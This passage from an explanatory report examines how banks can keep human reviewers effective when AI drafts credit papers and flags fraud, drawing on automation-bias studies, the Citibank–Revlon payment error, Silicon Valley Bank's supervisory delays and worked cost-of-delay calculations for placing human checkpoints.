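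| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study used one set of images, small enough to review in an afternoon, and the AI's advice was wrong 30% of the time, so the percentages don't carry over to a bank. The study does show that expertise in the task is not enough protection against AI mistakes.

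### Four causes of missed errors

A bank that finds its officers missing errors needs to know why, because training may help with lost skill but not with a heavy workload, which requires more time per file. The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

A long run of correct answers gives people a sensible reason to check less, which makes later mistakes easier to miss. The mammogram study is weaker proof of this effect than often assumed, because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first. Without a comparison group that began with mixed results, the study cannot show how much the good start contributed. An experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is more direct evidence that attitude matters. Participants with a more favourable view of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes while labelling data.

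The consultancy Deloitte argues in *AI Workforce Transformation* that trust in AI builds up in banks over months. It recommends tracking the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject, and treating a steady fall as a warning, though its examples are invented. The one relevant measurement from a financial firm, in *FinGround* (2026), shows no fall. Over four weeks, 24 analysts used a tool that checks AI answers against company filings, and their override rate stayed between 5.8% and 6.3%. The pilot was short, however, and had no control group. A falling rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers should reject fewer recommendations if the AI is improving.

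People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they aren't relying on a machine. In a 2005 experiment by the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. This is strong evidence about searching images, but researchers have yet to show how far it applies to reading credit papers. If it does apply, a better AI would make fewer errors, but reviewers would be more likely to miss each one.

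The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among pathologists, though there were too few cases to detect a modest change. When pathologists under pressure followed wrong advice, they may have followed it more closely. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected the AI less often when doing so took extra effort, which suggests that small demands on people's time matter even without a deadline.

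In daily work at the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues found that officers added 0.233 percentage points less profit, measured against the amount lent, on loans they approved in the two busiest hours of the day. Their average contribution over all loans was 0.209%, so in those hours it almost vanished. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to mental fatigue but did not measure fatigue itself, and officers might have saved simpler or more difficult cases for those hours.

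Loss of skill takes longest to appear. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a study of this loss among Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced an AI tool, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the tool. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

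There is less direct evidence from finance. In 2023 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a case study of an accounting firm whose staff had lost expertise over years of relying on software, without staff or managers fully recognising it. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found audit firms preparing for the same risk by controlling how they introduce AI tools and training junior auditors. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have designed experiments to test whether automation makes auditors less motivated and weakens their judgement in a later task, but their proposal has no results yet.

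The Chinese lender's history shows how an institution can lose skill even if no individual does. From 2021 until mid-2023, its AI decided every application without human involvement. When the lender wanted human judgement again, it hired experienced officers from other financial institutions, which works as long as other institutions are still training them.

### Three approvals for one mistaken payment

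The court record of Citibank's mistaken payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon shows in unusual detail how three people can approve the same mistake, though no AI was involved. Citibank administered a large loan to Revlon and passed the company's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest. It sent nearly $900 million, almost all of it Citibank's own money, because the payment also included the loan's entire outstanding principal, which was not due until 2023.

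The February 2021 decision by Judge Jesse Furman, of a federal court in New York, describes what happened. Revlon was replacing part of the loan, and Citibank needed to pay some lenders their interest early. As a workaround in the bank's loan software, staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirected the principal to an internal Citibank account known as a wash account. The redirection worked only if the user filled in three fields, as the bank's manual explained. The contractor in India who prepared the payment filled in only the one labelled "principal".

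The bank required three people to approve such a payment, which is stricter than ordinary maker-checker. A second contractor in India reviewed the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed the one field was enough. The manager was told in the approval request that the principal was going to the wash account, and replied that it looked good. The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank. The warning gave no amount, and staff expected it because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. Staff discovered the error the next day.

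If three approvers each miss one payment error in ten and check independently, only one error in a thousand will get past all of them. But if they share a mistaken belief about how the software works, all three will approve the payment, and adding more approvers with the same belief won't help. In the Revlon case, all three approvals depended on the same untested assumption. Two AI models can similarly give the same wrong answer.

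An independent check would have compared the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million Citibank meant to pay, and someone who had never used the software could have done it. The bakery's loan carries the same risk of a missed error if the analyst, credit officer and committee all rely on one AI-drafted paper.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022.

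### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to keep a reviewer's judgement independent is to ask for it before showing the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Some had to record their own reading of an X-ray before the AI's reading appeared. They agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

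The procedure made people more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. It would also add more time for a credit officer than for a radiologist, because a radiologist has to look at the image anyway, while an officer can approve a paper without opening the accounts. To save time, the officer could record only the one or two judgements on which the loan depends. For the bakery, the officer would work out from the accounts how much cash is likely to recur before reading the paper.

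### Showing evidence with the output

Evidence helps reviewers most when they can check it directly. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested a tool that helps securities regulators find companies exaggerating their use of AI. Fourteen analysts from two provincial securities bureaus reviewed cases with their standard tools, either alone or with reports that set out the evidence claim by claim. With the reports, they detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43.1% faster, with no significant rise in false alarms.

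That is the best result for any remedy here, and the remedy also saved time. But the study had very few participants, and the tool's developers ran it. The paper also reports that 92.9% of the analysts in the group with the reports found them useful. That matches 13 out of 14, which would put all 14 of the study's analysts in that group and leave none for the comparison group. The analysts were also checking companies with an AI's help, which is a different job from catching the AI's own mistakes.

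Other displays have worked less well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants given a detailed log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and became more confident, but they were no more accurate. A bank that judged the display only by speed and staff opinion would not have seen that accuracy hadn't improved.

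An explanation of an AI's answer is an even weaker safeguard if the reader cannot check it. In a randomised study summarised in JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made less accurate diagnoses when the AI was systematically biased. Images explaining the AI's predictions did not prevent this. The loan evaluators in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, however, benefited from seeing the algorithm's reasons, probably because they could check them against the application.

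People may also avoid evidence they would rather not see. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants lent money using an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers. They also undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions. An optional link to the accounts is therefore a weak safeguard. The analysts' tool in *FinGround* cited the exact table cell behind a figure. A bank could show that cell beside each important number, so that officers see it without asking.

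### Simplifying or withholding the AI's answer

Dreyfuss and Hoong replaced the AI's risk score with a statement of whether it was above or below 50%. Specialists who saw only this were four percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. The threshold has to suit the decision, since 50% did better than 30% or 70%. Such a signal gives an officer less to dispute, which helps when the officer would have wrongly overruled the AI but could do harm when the AI is wrong.

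A bank can also hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The 2023 study of clinicians estimated that withholding the AI's output in its least reliable range would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but the researchers did not test this on clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, examined a similar approach that uses a second model to select which predictions to withhold. With either approach, staff must do the withheld cases by hand, so each one reduces the time saved by AI. A bank using a second model would also need to test it for errors it shares with the first.

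### Planting errors

Planting known errors among real files can measure how well reviewers catch errors and keep them alert. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, kept people searching properly when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to stop people from missing rare targets had failed. The practice takes time, and people who look harder for something rare also raise more false alarms. Banks and researchers have not yet published a comparable test on AI-drafted credit files.

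Giving an officer who reviews 12 files a day one planted file every two days uses about 4% of the officer's capacity. After 100 working days, the officer will have seen 50 planted files. Under the rates assumed earlier, an officer spending 30 minutes on each file would miss about seven of them, and one spending 12 minutes would miss about 22. That gap is clear enough to show which officers are rushing, whereas results from ten planted files could easily mislead. A team of five could pool its results and learn within a month how the team as a whole is doing. The bank also needs a separate control to make sure it never pays out a planted loan that passes review.

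### Rotation and pay

Rotation can mean changing tasks during the day to limit fatigue, or changing who is responsible for a customer. There is better evidence from banking on the second practice. Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied a commercial bank that routinely rotated its loan officers among borrowers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower soon wrote more accurate reports containing more bad news, since their careers would suffer more if a successor uncovered the bad news than if they reported it themselves.

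The same incentive could work on officers who approve AI-drafted papers, if the next officer starts from the accounts rather than the earlier AI summary. Nobody has yet tested this with AI. Rotation also takes time, because each new officer must get to know the borrower, and it would not have helped Citibank if the replacements had held the same belief about the software.

Pay can change how carefully people review, with side effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to give the default rate on an officer's loans as much weight in pay as the number approved. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and favouritism toward people from their home town faded. But the losses from overruling the model on cases it handled well grew, and the busiest hours of the day began to have a measurable effect on the officers' results.

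## Which processes to speed up and which to leave slow

Most ways of catching more errors take time. A bank that used them on every payment, alert and loan would keep its customers waiting, and would sometimes lose more from the wait than from the errors. To decide where the extra time is worthwhile, it can compare what it would gain and lose by speeding up a single step of a process.

### Comparing delay with error

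The cost of delay is what an institution or its customers lose for each hour or day that a decision waits. Speeding up a step makes sense when:

time saved × cost of delay > added chance of an error × loss from the error

Only the added chance counts, since the slower process lets some errors through as well.

Suppose a bank's software detects an unusual run of payments leaving a business customer's account. An analyst would take four hours to reach the alert, and such alerts cost an average of £5,000 for each hour the payments continue. Software that blocks the account immediately saves £20,000 on average. It also adds a 5% chance of blocking a genuine customer, which costs about £200 in staff time and compensation, so the expected loss is £10.

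A bank could use AI to cut three days from the approval of a £50 million loan. Each day of waiting costs £2,000, so this saves £6,000. But the shorter review adds a 0.2% chance that the bank misses a problem and loses £20 million. The expected loss is £40,000, almost seven times the saving.

| | Automatic fraud block | Faster approval of a £50 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 4 hours | 3 days |
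| Cost of delay | £5,000 an hour | £2,000 a day |
| Saving from speed | £20,000 | £6,000 |
| Added chance of an error | 5% | 0.2% |
| Loss from the error | £200 | £20 million |
| Added expected loss | £10 | £40,000 |
| Decision | Speed up | Leave slow |

These figures are illustrative, and different ones could reverse either decision. The £5,000 is an average over real frauds and false alarms. If a real fraud costs £5,000 an hour but only one alert in 100 is real, immediate blocking saves an average of £200 per alert. It also blocks 99 genuine customers in every 100 alerts, which costs an average of £198 per alert if the analyst would have cleared them all. The bank would gain only £2 per alert, so it needs to know what share of its alerts are real frauds before it automates the block.

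For the loan, a faster decision would be better if the added chance of a loss were below 0.03%, or if delay cost more than about £13,300 a day. A company that will run out of cash on Friday could easily lose more than that.

The bank can check its fraud estimate quickly. If it blocks 1,000 accounts a week and the share blocked wrongly rises by five percentage points, that means 50 more wrong blocks each week, and customers will soon complain. If it makes 100 large loans a year, a 0.2% chance of an extra loss on each loan means one about every five years, and a 0.03% chance means one about every 33 years. The lending decision depends on which figure is right, but the bank might not be able to tell from its own losses for decades.

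A bank can estimate the figure sooner by breaking it into parts. Suppose 4% of credit papers for large loans contain a serious error, the shorter review misses an extra 25% of the errors that the bank plants as a test, and one missed error in five leads to the loss. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.2%. Until the bank has measurements like these, it is safer to keep the slower review for large loans, because it costs at most £6,000 more a loan and speeding up could cost several times as much.

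Speeding up a process must also shorten someone's wait. If the credit committee meets on Thursdays, finishing a paper on Monday instead of Wednesday does not bring the decision forward. But when 23 files are queued on a credit officer's desk, saving an hour on the first brings the other 22 forward by an hour.

Delay often does little harm before a deadline and a great deal after it. If the bakery's builder has promised to hold a price until 30 June, deciding on 25 June may serve the bakery as well as deciding on 10 June, but deciding on 1 July could cost it tens of thousands of pounds. An average cost per day would not show this jump.

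The people who supply the figures have interests of their own. A relationship manager who earns more by making the loan has reason to overstate the cost of delay, and a risk officer who would be blamed for a bad loan has reason to overstate the chance of error. The bank can ask each to justify their figures to the other, and later compare both sets with what happened.

### Mistakes the bank can undo

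The loss from an error depends on how quickly the bank can notice and reverse it. A wrongly blocked customer usually calls the same day, and an employee lifts the block. Citibank also noticed its mistaken Revlon payment by the next day, but it spent more than two years in court trying to recover the money.

A bank can often get most of the benefit of speed by taking a reversible action first. It can hold a suspicious payment within seconds and let an investigator decide later whether to close the account, since closing it might leave the customer unable to pay wages. It can tell a bakery on the day it applies that a loan looks possible, and commit the money only after an officer has checked the bakery's accounts. Provisional answers can be hard to withdraw, though, because an officer may want stronger grounds to refuse a customer the bank has already encouraged.

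Cheap, reversible errors can become expensive when software repeats them. Wrongly blocking one customer costs £200 in the example. A faulty update that blocked 100,000 customers at once would cost £20 million even at that rate, and the call centre could not lift all the blocks in a day. C. S. Setty, chairman of State Bank of India, warned in November 2026 that AI errors could cascade across interconnected systems, according to Business Standard. A bank should therefore estimate the loss from an error that affects every customer at once, as well as the loss from an error that affects only one.

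### Work that is cheap to check

Speeding up a process is safer when someone can check the result in much less time than it took to produce. In the bakery's credit paper, the bank can copy the figures faster, because software can check them against the totals in the accounts, and leave the judgement about the warehouse money at its present pace.

Setty made a similar distinction. He said AI was most effective where a bank could define the parameters, had relevant data and could assess the outcome. In a crisis or an unfamiliar strategic decision, he considered the board's collective experience and independent judgement indispensable.

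One bank's model sorts about 23,000 branches into four groups by fraud risk, which helps the bank decide which to audit first. Auditors who visit a branch can find out whether the model was right about it, but they learn nothing about a risky branch that the model ranked low and nobody visited. A bank that uses such a ranking should therefore still audit some low-ranked branches at random. Lending has the same problem, because a bank sees which of its borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

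### Waiting that does useful work

During a three-day wait, reviewers may be asking questions about a loan, or the file may be sitting unread in an inbox. The bank can find out by going through 100 recent loans and listing what changed during the wait, such as a condition that the officer added or a fact that arrived late. If the files sat unread, the bank can shorten the wait without shortening the review. But waiting on all 100 loans costs £600,000 at the earlier figures, so the wait pays for itself if it prevents a single £20 million loss. An unchanged file doesn't prove that the wait was useless either, since analysts may write more careful papers when they expect questions.

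Waiting also gives people outside the institution time to act. A customer whose account the bank intends to close needs time to open another, however quickly AI drafted the closure letter. Public consultations and central banks' fixed calendars for setting interest rates give outsiders time to prepare.

The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) recently changed how it handles applications to start a bank. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* that the agency now aims to give a conditional answer within 120 days and a final one within the next 12 months, once the founders have supplied more information and finished setting up. AI could help FDIC staff read applications sooner, but it would do much less to shorten the time founders need to set up a bank.

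The FDIC has proposed that filings for small mergers count as approved after 21 days unless the agency asks for more information. This would end idle waiting, but if AI helped banks file many more applications and staff fell behind, some mergers could go through unexamined. The proposal would also raise the limit for a small merger from 10% to 25% of the buyer's assets. A bank with $200 billion in assets could then use this process to buy one with $50 billion, unless another condition excluded the deal.

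### Silicon Valley Bank and the price of caution

In other cases, waiting is more dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023 after US Federal Reserve officials had spent years noting its weaknesses. AI played no part, but few cases of slow review have such a detailed public record.

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them and said it needed to raise capital. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March. Together these sums came to about 85% of the bank's deposits.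 State regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

| Bank | Withdrawals | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2008 | About $10 billion | 8 days | $1.25 billion |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | More than $40 billion | 1 day | More than $40 billion |

The supervisors had much more time to act than the depositors gave the bank. In May 2021 they rated its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) as strong. An examination that November produced six findings about basic weaknesses in how it managed liquidity. Staff questioned whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon after judging the bank satisfactory in July. The earlier rating had become the default, and they found it hard to change.

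Supervisors were just as slow to act on interest rate risk. Examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The first downgrade of any kind since 2017 came in August 2022. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management and controls, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

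By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had, and the team supervising it had grown from about eight people to 20. The supervisors still did not decide in time. The reviewers called their approach too deliberative, with too much weight on gathering evidence and reaching consensus.

Reasonable people can underestimate the cost of delay because waiting usually causes no visible harm. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance each month of a failure that would cost $10 billion, and that acting now would prevent it. Each month of waiting then costs $100 million on average, but in most months nothing happens. A supervisor who judges the cost of delay by the previous month's events will put it at zero until the bank fails. At $100 million a month, fairly weak evidence would justify a modest step, such as ordering the bank to test its emergency borrowing.

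In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank did not test whether it could borrow through the discount window, the Federal Reserve's facility for lending to banks against collateral, and it lacked the collateral arrangements to borrow. The reviewers thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. Nobody could have done that work properly during the two-day run, so a bank and its supervisors have to finish slow tasks like these in advance to be able to move fast in a crisis.

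### Disagreement about why supervisors were slow

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* gives four causes of the failure. The bank's directors and managers did not manage its risks. Supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did not make it fix known problems quickly enough. Finally, the Federal Reserve loosened its rules for banks of this size after Congress passed a law in 2018, and a shift in supervisory policy raised the burden of proof on examiners and made some reluctant to escalate problems. *Key Takeaways* adds that stricter rules might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

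The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, disagreed the following month in *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. It accepted that managers and supervisors had failed, but blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions rather than deregulation.

A second official account also rejects it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's current vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review from the consultancy Starling and outlined its first findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling blamed confusion about who had authority to decide and a longstanding culture of risk aversion, in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It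 concluded that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision until October 2021, had caused the delay.

The accounts also differ on why the run was so fast. In 2023 the reviewers wrote that social media had fuelled it. Consultants for the new review found no evidence that social media triggered or accelerated it. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 96% of the online discussion came after failure had become inevitable, and that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Large uninsured depositors who belonged to the same network of investors and technology firms could have withdrawn their money quickly without reading anything online.

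Bowman also said that supervisors raised 54 matters with the bank from 2019 until its failure and that none addressed its core interest rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Yet the 2023 review lists the six liquidity findings and one, from November 2022, about unreliable modelling of interest rate risk. Both can be true only if a finding about how a bank measures or manages a risk does not count as addressing the risk itself. Her broader point holds either way, because dozens of findings can keep supervisors busy without removing the largest danger. An AI tool that helped examiners write more findings could make that problem worse.

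Both reviews are part of a political dispute. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, commissioned the first and argued in his cover letter, published by the Federal Reserve (2023), that the failure revealed weaknesses in regulation as well as supervision. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had questioned Starling's links to Quarles, said the new findings appeared to rewrite history. A June letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) cites the 2023 review as evidence that the effort to change supervisory culture did affect staff. Settling this point would require comparing how quickly supervisors escalated similar problems before and after the policy changed.

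The reviews themselves involved a trade-off between speed and care. In the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff warned that they had only from 13 March to 28 April to do their work, and that a longer review might reach different conclusions. Bowman said in October 2026 that the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had relied on such quickly compiled reports without questioning them.

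Taking longer caused its own problems. Several former Federal Reserve employees refused to speak to Starling's founder, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary report as assessing the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The preliminary report is therefore a weak basis for overturning the 2023 account, though it may well be right about the culture of caution.

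The economist Amit Seru points out in *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*, an Arabic-language newspaper column, that both reviews agree supervisors acted far too late. He traces the delay to personal incentives. A supervisor who acts and turns out to be wrong faces criticism from politicians and bankers, while one who waits may see the problem disappear, or surface so late that nobody is to blame. When waiting does cause harm, it falls mostly on other people. Angeloni and Claessens, in *Slow-Burning Risks*, describe similar incentives for European supervisors, who rarely get credit for containing a risk and are severely punished when they fail.

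Bowman's remedy is to make responsibility clearer. The Federal Reserve will organise supervision into five regions, each with a leader who answers for it, because the growing number of committees had delayed action and made it unclear who was accountable, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). Examiners can also raise concerns directly with senior officials through monthly reports.

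Seru thinks this leaves supervisors' incentives unchanged. He suggests that AI analyse everything supervisors collect and flag any bank whose risks have materially worsened. Supervisors could still wait, but they would have to explain why, and the Federal Reserve would have to protect those who made reasonable decisions that turned out badly. The idea suits this case because supervisors already had the information but lacked a reason to act on it. It would work only if the explanations went to someone who could overrule the supervisors, and if flags were rare enough that supervisors did not write the same explanation every time.

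### How fast banks should adopt AI

Introducing AI slowly also carries risks for a bank. In its June consultation, the Financial Stability Board said that institutions may need to consider the implications of not adopting AI, which could limit their ability to manage risks such as fraud. But the Board presents its 12 practices as a menu, recommends stronger ones where AI performs critical functions, and says it does not intend to influence business decisions about particular technologies.

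The argument for speed is strongest in cyber defence. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system, has warned that the time between the first use of a software weakness and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. A bank that takes five days to test and approve a software fix has nine days to spare if mass attacks begin after two weeks. If they begin after six hours, it is exposed for more than four and a half days. Faster attacks make delay much riskier, but the bank still has to weigh that risk against the possible losses from an untested fix, which can also stop payments.

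Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in November 2026 that AI could tip the balance toward attackers, at least in the short run, because financial institutions may face higher costs and tighter constraints when they use it for defence. In the same speech, Vujčić listed the faster adoption of AI among the sources of risk to the financial system, according to Bentzien's *Vujcic*. Four days later, Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported that another ECB official, Cornelia Holthausen, had warned that rapid advances in AI pose multiple risks to financial stability. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, had said in June that Europe could not stop AI but could prepare for it, according to The Next Web (2026).

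Setty argues that institutions must adopt AI no faster than they can govern it, particularly where decisions have serious financial, legal or ethical consequences. His bank is nonetheless moving from individual uses of AI to adoption across the whole organisation, so he is not arguing for a halt.

*Banks need to pump the brakes on artificial intelligence adoption*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that pressure to adopt AI is itself a reason to slow down. It contends that many institutions are automating work they do not understand well or carry out consistently, which produces "faster confusion at scale". It recommends starting with narrow uses whose results a bank can measure. The article rests on its author's experience and offers no data, but a bank can easily test the claim on itself by giving two credit officers the same file and comparing what they check. If they check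 different things, using AI will not settle which officer is right.

Much of this disagreement goes away when people discuss the same step. The Financial Stability Board uses fraud detection as its example of what a bank may lose by not using AI. Delay in detecting fraud is expensive, and most errors are easy to correct. Setty's strongest warnings are about consequential decisions. A bank could follow both by automating its fraud alerts this year and leaving its process for large loans unchanged.

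The ECB's concern is harder to resolve, because a bank counts its own losses and not those of the whole system. Lagarde cited a warning that firms relying on similar AI models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price movements. Each firm could weigh delay against error and find faster trading worthwhile, while together they made markets less stable. A bank also counts a customer who goes to a quicker rival as a loss from delay, although the customer still gets the loan. Both effects push banks to move faster than would be best for everyone, which gives regulators a reason to intervene. US regulators seem unlikely to do so soon. Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026) reports that they prefer broad guardrails to detailed rules, which leaves banks to choose their own pace.

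A bank should also ask whether it could return to its old process if it lost access to the AI model. In June a US export-control directive led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access to them, abruptly cutting off European users. Access to one returned weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations vetted by the US government. A bank that had used such a model to draft its credit papers could have returned to its old, slower process within days if it had kept its analysts. Otherwise, it would have had to recruit experienced people while its customers waited.

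## Where human checkpoints belong

Once a bank knows which steps deserve a person's time, it has to decide what that person should look at. An employee can approve the rule a system follows, approve each action it takes, handle only unusual cases, or examine a sample afterwards. The choice affects how many decisions one person can cover and how far a mistake spreads before anyone sees it.

### Approving the rule

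The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day, such as card payments and activity in its app, far more than people could read. When the agent finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses how serious the pattern is and drafts a rule to detect it. Analysts in the fraud team review and approve every new rule before software applies it to millions of payments.

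The Board says the agent contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. Losses could have fallen partly for other reasons, and the Board does not say how many proposed rules analysts rejected or how many genuine customers the rules blocked. *Response to Consultation*, by Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticises the 20% as a headline result without the detail another bank would need to copy the controls.

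A rule is fairly easy to check because the bank can run it on old payments first. Suppose a proposed rule would have stopped 400 payments last month, 300 of them fraudulent. The analyst can look at the 100 genuine payments and decide whether stopping the fraud justifies blocking them. That may take an hour, and the decision covers every payment until someone changes the rule.

A mistake in the rule also applies to every payment. If the bank handles five million payments a day, a badly drafted rule that stops one genuine payment in 1,000 blocks about 5,000 on its first day. Testing the rule on old payments can't show how it will treat customers who change their habits next month. The analysts can limit the damage by applying a new rule to 1% of payments for a day, so that the same mistake would block about 50.

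### Approving each action

An employee who releases the bakery's £2 million is a human in the loop, and the checkpoint covers a single action. In its June draft, the Board suggested that this arrangement suits decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For agents that handle money, it suggested that one or two people approve payments above a certain value. It also suggested that a bank could let an agent prepare a payment without giving it direct access to the payment system.

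Having a person approve each action works best when the items differ from one another and a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse. It uses up review capacity faster than any other kind of checkpoint, since the credit officer can properly check only 12 files a day. It works badly when nearly every request is obviously fine, because reviewers then check less.

Approvers need to see what a payment will do. In the Revlon case, the approval request sent to Citibank's final approver described what staff intended but did not show that $900 million was about to leave the bank. An AI agent's description of its own action has the same weakness, so the bank should take the amount, recipient and date in the approval request from the payment system.

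### Handling exceptions

A bank can also let an AI agent act alone unless an approval trigger, a condition set in advance, requires it to ask a person first. For example, an agent that pays the bank's suppliers could settle every invoice that matches an order, but ask an employee whenever a supplier's account number has changed, since fraudsters often send false notices of new bank details.

The condition that triggers human review also determines how many reviewers are needed. If the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and 5% meet the condition, an employee who spends seven minutes on each of the 50 is busy for almost six hours. A stricter condition that caught 10% would require a second employee. Seven minutes may also be too few, because the invoices left after software has settled the simple ones are harder than the average invoice was before.

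When staff review only cases that meet set conditions, they miss errors that meet none of them. The Board gives the example of a chatbot that brings in staff when its answer has a low confidence score or when software detects that the customer is frustrated. The chatbot would not bring in staff if it quoted the wrong overdraft rate with a high confidence score to a customer who didn't seem frustrated. Triggers that use outside facts, such as a mismatch between the quoted rate and the bank's price list, don't rely on the system to detect its own mistake.

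### Sampling afterwards

Where a bank can easily correct mistakes, it can act first and check some of the results later. A bank whose AI writes to customers could send the letters at once and have staff check a sample the next day. If 1% of the letters state the wrong interest rate, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If staff find one, the bank can search the other letters and send corrections. The sample has to be random, because people would have noticed the odd-looking letters anyway.

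The Board also recommends that customers be able to challenge an AI's output, for example by appealing against a refused loan. Appeals give the bank some evidence about wrong refusals, which a sample of approved loans can't provide, but many people who are wrongly refused will go elsewhere instead of appealing.

A single loan can pass through several human checkpoints. When a bakery applies for a loan, for example, senior managers have approved the lending standards, an officer approves the loan, an AI agent asks a person for help when it finds that some of the bakery's cash came from selling property, and auditors later examine a sample of loans.

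### Sorting files by the cost of an error

The credit officer who receives 30 AI-drafted files a day and has six hours for review can use the same reasoning. Equal treatment gives each file 12 minutes. Suppose that six of the files are high-stakes, such as large loans with little collateral, and that an escaped error in one of them costs 20 units. An escaped error in any of the 24 routine files costs one unit. As before, 5% of files contain an error, and an officer who spends t minutes on a file misses a share e^(−t/15) of the errors. The expected loss a day for each group is:

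number of files × 5% × share of errors missed × cost of an error

At 12 minutes a file, the officer misses 45% of errors. Losses are 2.7 units a day on the high-stakes files and about 0.5 on the routine ones, or about 3.2 in total. The high-stakes files, which are a fifth of all files, account for more than four-fifths of the loss.

The officer could instead spend 40 minutes on each high-stakes file, four hours in total, and use the other two hours to check four routine files for 30 minutes each. The remaining 20 routine files would go through unread. The table compares this with other ways of spending the day.

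| Minutes per high-stakes file | Minutes per routine file | Escaped errors a day | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.67 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 30 for four files, none for the other 20 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
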